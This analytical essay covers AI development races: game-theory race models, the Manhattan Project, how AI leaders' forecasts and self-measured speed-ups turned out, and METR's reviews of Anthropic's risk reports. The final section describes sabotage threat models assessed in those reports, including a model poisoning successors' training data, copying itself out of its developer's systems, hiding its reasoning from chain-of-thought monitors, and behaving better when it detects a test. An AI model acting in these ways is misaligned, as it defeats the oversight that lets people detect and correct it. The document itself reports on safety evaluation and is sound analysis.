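*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models perfectly rational teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works well and a 30% chance of disaster.

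A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1, but neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting its safety level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. It would also add a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

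If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.7 and wins, with a 30% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, which is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader were any more cautious, the other team could overtake it by cutting precautions further, and would have a reason to do so.

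So the same two teams run a risk of 0%, 30% or 70%, depending only on what they know. Averaged over all possible capabilities, with µ still at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
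| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has to choose one level of caution for every situation, including those in which it is far ahead, whereas a team that knows a rival is close behind can see that a little less caution may decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues compared ignorance, private knowledge and public knowledge, and found that ignorance is always the safest. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but only when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

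Nobody in the model is overconfident. The winning team knows exactly how likely it is to cause a disaster, and accepts that risk because otherwise another team would win. A company could therefore estimate its risk accurately and still go much too fast from everyone else's point of view.

Overconfidence can still make the race worse by increasing enmity. An AI company that thinks its rivals are careless will see their success as a danger and accept more risk to prevent it. If it has overplaced itself, and its rivals are in fact about as careful as it is, it is taking that extra risk for nothing. For two fully informed teams in the table, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%.

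The model leaves out a lot. The teams choose their precautions once, at the start, and cannot watch one another, make agreements or slow down later. Precautions always reduce speed, although in practice some safety work also improves the product.

### Race models of 2025 and 2026

More recent models differ mainly in their assumptions about losing and about what rivals can see. Under ordinary investment theory, a company should wait before making an investment that is uncertain, irreversible and possibly ruinous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents AI as an exception because fear of being beaten can outweigh the value of waiting, even though a catastrophe would hit everyone.

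*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for countries, arguing that they could agree to a moratorium out of self-interest. A player that races accepts a 15% chance of disaster, which is worth 0. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If two equally matched players both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2. Racing would bring only 0.85 even if it guaranteed victory, so it is the better choice only if W is above 0.3. Whether racing is rational therefore depends on how much worse it is to come second, which is also what enmity measures in the older model. A leader who describes a rival's victory as a calamity is claiming that W is high, usually without much evidence.

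At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask when two profit-seeking firms would stop. A firm gains from continuing as long as the percentage rise in its future profits exceeds the risk of losing them all. If another month of development would raise future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. It stops once the risk reaches 3%.

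If each firm can see at once when the other stops, rivalry cannot push them beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster news does not always help, because when trust is moderate, each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped, and neither goes first.

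In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate in the background. The leading firm's capability poses no danger as long as it stays at or below what safety research can handle. When the risk beyond that point is low, the only stable outcome of the kind they mainly study is a race. When the risk is high, firms advance only as fast as safety research allows. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond.

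These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the danger, because the two concern different kinds of information. A company that knows how capable a rival is can judge how much it would gain by cutting a corner today. If it instead knows whether the rival has slowed down, it can slow down in return. A regulator could try to make companies' pace visible while keeping their technical position private, though in practice one often reveals the other.

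In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster hurts firms only by ending their profits. If firms also cared about what everyone else would lose, they would stop sooner. Even firms that manage to cooperate may therefore go faster than the public would want.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate the harm from racing. It covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field of science. When three companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When they share a limit on the computing power used to make AI more capable, set to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. If only one company adopts that limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit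 is lost.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest between the companies so that they would race at the speed he had assumed, so the model cannot be evidence that competition causes that speed. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest will produce the assumed behaviour. The result about a single company's restraint is more useful because it does not wholly favour either side. It supports the companies' claim that slowing down alone would achieve little, but it also implies that racing may be much worse than what they could achieve together.

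There is very little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

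The predictions Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, they found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in the fullest statistical models. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, but the effect was weaker than the paper's title suggests, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move. The risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment does not show how people treat a danger they impose on everyone.

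### The atomic bomb after the German threat faded

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb, continued after the original reason for the race had disappeared. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, who had begun experiments towards a bomb in Britain for the same reason, moved to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944. That November, an Allied intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers belonging to the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker which showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up and left Los Alamos at the end of the year, but almost nobody followed him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists tested their bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

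The project may have become an end in itself. The physicist Richard Feynman later said that his mistake was to forget why he had joined, so he did not think to reconsider when Germany fell. Robert Wilson, another Los Alamos physicist, recalled that nobody around him had thought of stopping after the German defeat, and wished that he had. Rotblat wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985 that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and that some feared for their careers.

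The bomb project also had a large sunk cost. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office of war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that a failure would bring a harsh investigation. He observed that even eminent scientists might continue a project instead of admitting that it had failed, and he suggested a review by a few scientists with no connection to it. When Roosevelt raised a proposal for outside reviewers that month, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought it rather silly. By Stimson's later account in *Harper's Magazine*, he answered by giving the president a list of the distinguished scientists already working on the bomb, four of them Nobel laureates. Their eminence was good evidence that the bomb could work, but the review was meant to check their judgement.

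There is also a strong case that continuing was sound. The United States was still fighting Japan, and Rotblat acknowledged that some colleagues stayed in the hope of saving American lives. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan, so officials did not invent this purpose afterwards to justify the expense. By late 1944 the government had built most of the huge factories. A newcomer who wanted to end the war quickly could reasonably have paid for the rest, even ignoring the money already spent.

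Other historians have emphasised rivalry with the Soviet Union. Rotblat remembered hearing General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that a wish to impress Moscow influenced the decision to use the bomb, and historians still dispute how much that wish mattered. If Groves meant what he said, the end of the German threat changed little for him because he already had another rival in mind.

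The verdict differs for the government and for Feynman. The government had reasons to continue that would have persuaded a newcomer to join, whatever one thinks of how it used the bomb. Feynman, by his own account, did not reconsider, so he could not have noticed if those reasons had been bad. An AI company that joined the race because it distrusted the leader would be in a similar position once it overtook that leader. It might find good new reasons to continue, but it would need to look for them and ask whether they would have persuaded its founders to start.

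### What reduces escalation

The best-known field evidence for bringing in new people comes from banks, which have to decide when to admit that a borrower will not repay. In *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, their banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. This fits the idea that the old managers had been reluctant to admit their mistakes. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off loans early, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and look better in later years.

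*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) examines a bank that was already trying to prevent escalation in its commercial lending. Closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced it. But because the bank intervened when a borrower's risk rating got worse, some lenders resisted the downgrade. They kept control of the loan and then committed more to the borrower. An AI company whose test results trigger costly safeguards gives its staff a similar motive to find that a model has not crossed the threshold. A check that depends on ratings from the people being checked may therefore be least reliable in the most important cases.

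In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin asked managers whether to continue with a new product after a disappointing launch. Many chose to continue even when they had reliable information about its prospects. It helped to commit to a stopping rule before the results came in, or to hand the decision to someone who had not approved the launch. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested similar advice in a working organisation. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones, but none for trying to make failure less risky.

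A gentler remedy is to judge people on how they make a decision rather than on how it turns out, so they have less to fear from admitting failure. Itamar Simonson and Staw reported in 1992 that this reduced escalation. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original as closely as possible but did not reproduce its effects, so they ran another with even stronger accountability. Telling a company's leaders to follow a careful process is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

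The if-then commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks are a kind of stopping rule, and the research gives some reason to value them. In Boulding and colleagues' experiment, though, no competitor gained on the managers while they held back. A new chief executive at an AI company would be free of the predecessor's pride but would inherit the same rivals, just as a newcomer in the dollar auction inherits Ann's debts. A stopping rule will be hardest to keep when a competitor is close behind, and if it has an exception for what competitors do, it may not apply when the company most needs it.

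## How AI leaders' forecasts and self-measurements have turned out

A forecast with a date can be clearly tested, whereas a strategy may never be. The heads of AI companies have made many forecasts, and enough have come due to compare them with what outsiders expected. The companies have also begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own work, and they have far better information about this than anyone else.

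### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI, found that most forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, though people often accuse AI companies of hype. He compared numerical forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Some of the forecasts were his own, and he checked whether the results fell inside the ranges he had given. Others came from a survey of AI researchers or from LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events.

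Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were almost the only people who overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd writes that anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
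| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

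Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most, so the typical panellist missed by more. The last row refers to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one of the seven, or substantially helping to, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution within about a year. This miss alone could be chance, but the experts' other wrong forecasts were also mostly too low.

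Outside researchers also underestimated how much AI would speed up the development of further AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had not expected a substantial speed-up either, until METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

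Insiders predicted capabilities better than most outsiders did, but how much skill this shows is less clear. Todd traces many of his own errors to the speed-up in AI progress in 2024, which he was unsure would last. It did last, and that made hundreds of people wrong on many questions at once, much as one market crash had made hundreds of finance chiefs wrong. A leader who always expects rapid progress will look skilled in such a period but not in a slow one. Leaders also choose what to predict, whereas panellists have to answer the questions they are given.

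People outside the frontier companies have also made good forecasts. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. Even that scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Other outsiders have started to catch up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026.

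### When AI would write 90% of the code

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first forecast was due between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's own code by the end of 2025 and almost all of it by July 2026. If Amodei meant Anthropic, what he forecast would take six months took at most 16, which is within Todd's rule of thumb.

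But Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His words suggest he meant the whole software industry, where the share was far lower when the deadline passed. As late as February 2026, METR estimated that about 4% of GitHub commits (saved changes on the largest site for sharing code) came from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The true share of AI-written code was higher, because programmers also use other AI tools and paste in AI-written code under their own names, but nobody has measured it worldwide. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer concluded that Amodei was probably wrong but the true figure might be pretty high.

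Even if the forecast of 90% had been correct, programmers who wrote only a tenth of the code would not necessarily have got ten times as much done. Redwood Research guessed that they would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Amodei himself said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was secure.

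### Which predictions people remember

Several other predictions did worse. In late 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Altman predicted that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks both as misses. But programmers were widely using agents by the end of 2025, so the verdict on Altman depends on what counts as joining the workforce. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, predicted that within a year companies would have AI employees with their own memories, roles and passwords. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (2026) called this "dead wrong" a year later.

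By September 2026, five of the ledger's 11 forecasts had been settled, and only one was correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This looks much worse for AI leaders than Todd's findings but is compatible with them, partly because the ledger covers what its compilers consider the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. The ledger also scores forecasts as right or wrong, whereas Todd measures how late they were. Amodei's forecast of 90% therefore counts as a miss in the ledger, just as it would if AI still wrote no code.

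The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that proved false or are still open, so it cannot show how many predictions came true. Its entries go back to a 1958 promise that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

Forecasters can, conversely, select the predictions that came true. Amodei told his audience at the Council that in 2019 he and his colleagues had expected AI models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years, and that others had scoffed. He used this success to support a new forecast, in which he was 70% to 80% confident, that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel laureates across many fields in two to four years. The earlier forecast was impressive, but the audience had no list of his other forecasts from 2019. The new one has until March 2029 to come true, and a single result will not show whether 70% to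 80% was the right level of confidence.

Selection also affects who becomes a leader. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right, and anyone who consults only those three will take them for experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested in Fortune in 2025 that people who are very optimistic about present AI techniques are more likely to work on them. The techniques then succeeded, so the optimists now run the largest companies. They may have understood something others missed, but successful optimists would be in charge even if all of them had guessed.

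Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks journalists should report executives' conflicts of interest and past record alongside each new prediction. In *Promises are cheap* he argues that executives risk nothing by making such predictions. His proposal is sensible, and it should apply to critics too. According to Todd, Marcus dismissed a July 2025 forecast about AI's progress in mathematics by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as "pure fantasy", and AI went on to make the progress Schmidt had predicted.

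### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell how much AI has already helped them. The researchers, at METR, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose the ones on which AI was allowed.

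The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. At those rates, for a task that takes an hour without AI, they would expect to need 46 minutes, take 71, and afterwards believe they had taken about 48. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had only a description of the study, had predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

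These programmers knew the work and recorded their own hours. But programmers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so each had to imagine how long the other version would have taken. Employees have to do the same when their company asks how much AI speeds them up.

The slowdown result is now out of date, since it applied to AI tools from the first half of 2025. The programmers were working on large, mature projects they already knew well, and fewer than half had used the main tool before. Because there were so few of them, the 95% confidence interval for the effect was wide, from 2% to 39% more time.

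METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the time needed by 18% for the first group and 4% for the second, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thinks the real saving was larger, because the people and tasks that gained most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

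Surveys avoid the problem of missing volunteers, but they again rely on people to imagine working without AI. *Measuring the self-reported impact of early-2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (ClawdBytes, 2026) summarises a METR survey from spring 2026 in which the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if people use AI for many small jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

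### Anthropic's measurements of itself

In March 2026, the median answer among Anthropic's staff was that AI had raised their output fourfold. A month later the company wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Both could be true, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not multiply in the same way. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then by a standard economic formula their total output would be the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times its old level. Using a formula of Greenblatt's that accounts for computing power, Kwa converts this into an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

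The eightfold figure may be inflated. AI can use more lines to do the same job, and Kwa's colleagues at METR often have it write things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa roughly estimates from the 2025 trial that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, which would reduce the gain for researchers from 2.8 to about 2. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

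Anthropic had also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, guessing that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. Here an outside critic thought Anthropic was understating how consequential its AI was. A low estimate of the AI's effect suits the company in one respect, because it leaves more room before the twofold speed-up that its safety policy treats as a threshold, but this does not prove that anyone adjusted the estimate.

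*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports a different measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does. Anthropic used the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" at the second-highest level, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, means that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, and that none of the work was fully autonomous.

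Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of the work, made from Slack messages and other internal records. If those ratings give AI too much credit, the figure will be too high, and adding more records will not correct it. The figure would also be too high if staff write more about their AI agents than about their own thinking. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch AI also used AI to estimate how much time engineers save, but it calls those estimates noisy and treats them as an upper bound.

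The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the company works. If Claude led tasks that used to fill 26% of everyone's time and finished them instantly, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. Anthropic plans to admit embedded evaluators who are supposed to verify such figures, and they could start by rating a sample of the same tasks without Claude's help.

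### From forecasting capabilities to judging safety

If company leaders foresaw the progress of AI better than most, people might reasonably trust them more on its dangers. But skill at one kind of forecast does not always carry over to another. In Todd's comparison, the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation on geopolitics, were further off on AI than almost anyone else.

AI capabilities have improved rapidly without comparably large economic effects so far. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the promised growth and job losses are. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and he considers them correct so far.

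A company can also help its capability forecasts come true by buying more computing power or telling its engineers to let AI write the code. It has much less influence over whether rivals copy its precautions or governments respond in time, and its strategy depends on both. Average test scores have risen fairly steadily, but safety can depend on one rare failure that no trend predicts. Amodei made much the same point at the Council when he said that developers don't truly know what their models can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

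The consequences of a wrong forecast also differ. If a leader predicts a change in coding within six months and it takes 18, the forecast is still nearly as useful. But suppose a company expects to build a dangerous model in a year and to finish the safeguard for it in six months. If the model arrives on time and the safeguard takes 18 months, the company will have to hold the model back for half a year or use it without the safeguard.

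## Outside reviews of the companies' own risk assessments

Since 2025, outsiders have sometimes assessed a company's claims using much of the same evidence the company used. These reviews cover claims about models, not whole strategies. Most are METR's reviews of Anthropic, which has let METR read confidential versions of its risk reports. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's risk rating every time but often criticized how the company had reached it.

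### A practice run in 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. The report (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, the advocate of rough early commitments, was one of the report's four main authors.

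The report covered nine ways sabotage might happen. For example, a model could spoil safety research, poison the training data of its successors or copy itself out of the company's computers. Three general claims supported the low rating: that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

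According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a critique by one of its own teams, samples from its safety tests and other internal evidence. The reviewers sent the company a checklist of assumptions that its argument needed, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether the accounts matched. They had completed only one interview by the time they published, and it turned up no substantial inconsistency. They could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into each new model.

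The checklist exposed a mistake. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. This monitoring works poorly if training has taught the model to leave such signs out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff could have found this out earlier, but they did so only when METR asked. It looks like an honest error, since the company itself found the evidence against its first answer.

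METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might have learned to act on a bad goal without writing about it, much as people act on instinct. It also thought Anthropic was too sure that the model had not behaved better in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. METR considered both possibilities unlikely to matter much in a model of such limited ability. It asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would have changed the conclusion, and to make more predictions about its models in advance.

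An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. An issue counted as significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without threatening the overall conclusion. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. Reviews are meant to prompt such improvements, but Anthropic's published report is therefore a poor measure of how well the company judges its models without outside help, and the first draft of that report would be a better one.

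METR avoided this problem in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It had received one version of the report on 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and it published a separate review of each. It advised readers to rely on its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for the unrevised February version.

Anthropic again rated the risk very low but not negligible, and METR, which had seen the unredacted report, again agreed. But METR found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests for harmful tendencies had missed some mild misbehaviour, so other misbehaviour might remain undiscovered, and Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in tests because it detected that it was being tested. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks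 without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

### A correct rating on inadequate evidence

The sharpest disagreement came in May 2026, over Anthropic's February risk report. The report had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. An AI that could do the work of whole research teams might produce a new weapon, or a much more powerful AI, before anyone had time to prepare. After seeing non-public material as well as the report, METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

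Anthropic's case depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey provided at most a little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer choices were too coarse. For example, if 18% of a company's researchers believed a model could do their job, a random sample of 15 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. A question with only a few possible answers also cannot distinguish a model that falls just short of doing the job from one that falls far short.

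One person left a survey question blank, and Anthropic's summary counted it as a "no". This may have been a simple mistake, and one answer would hardly have changed the result. But it treated missing evidence as reassuring in a survey that much of the argument depended on, and the company did not catch the error before sending out the report.

METR also pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Programmers in its 2025 trial overrated how much AI helped them. If people tend to do this, staff who say that a model cannot replace them may be somewhat credible. But employees may also know that a "yes" would bring their company costly new safeguards.

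METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had based its argument on whether its models could automate research completely, and had overlooked the possibility that they would speed it up substantially long before that. A model that never completes a research project alone could still help people build a dangerous successor in half the time.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of what it had learned since Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated it in any of them. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned revisions to the report, but again told readers to rely on its review of the original.

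Anthropic may have got the rating right because its staff worked with the model every day and knew that it could not run a research programme, even if the survey was a poor way to show it. Less charitably, the company may have already expected a low rating and stopped looking once it had something to support it. The episode does not show which explanation is correct, because a sound method and a careless one would both give the right answer for a model that was far from dangerous. The two methods would give different answers for a model that was close to dangerous, which is why METR recommended leading indicators, measures that start to move before a danger arrives.

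### The August 2026 report and its two reviews

Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Both decisions suggest that the company was not set on reassuring the public.

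Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR had made this point in both of its sabotage reviews. Anthropic included a review of its assessment by Claude, though a model is a questionable judge of whether similar models can be trusted. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review.

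METR reviewed two sections, with very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they have to take its facts on trust. Such reviewers would probably have missed the mistake about training pressure in 2025, which came out only because METR could ask follow-up questions.

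METR reviewed the section on automated research with access to a private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the safety policy's early warning threshold of a twofold speed-up.

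METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

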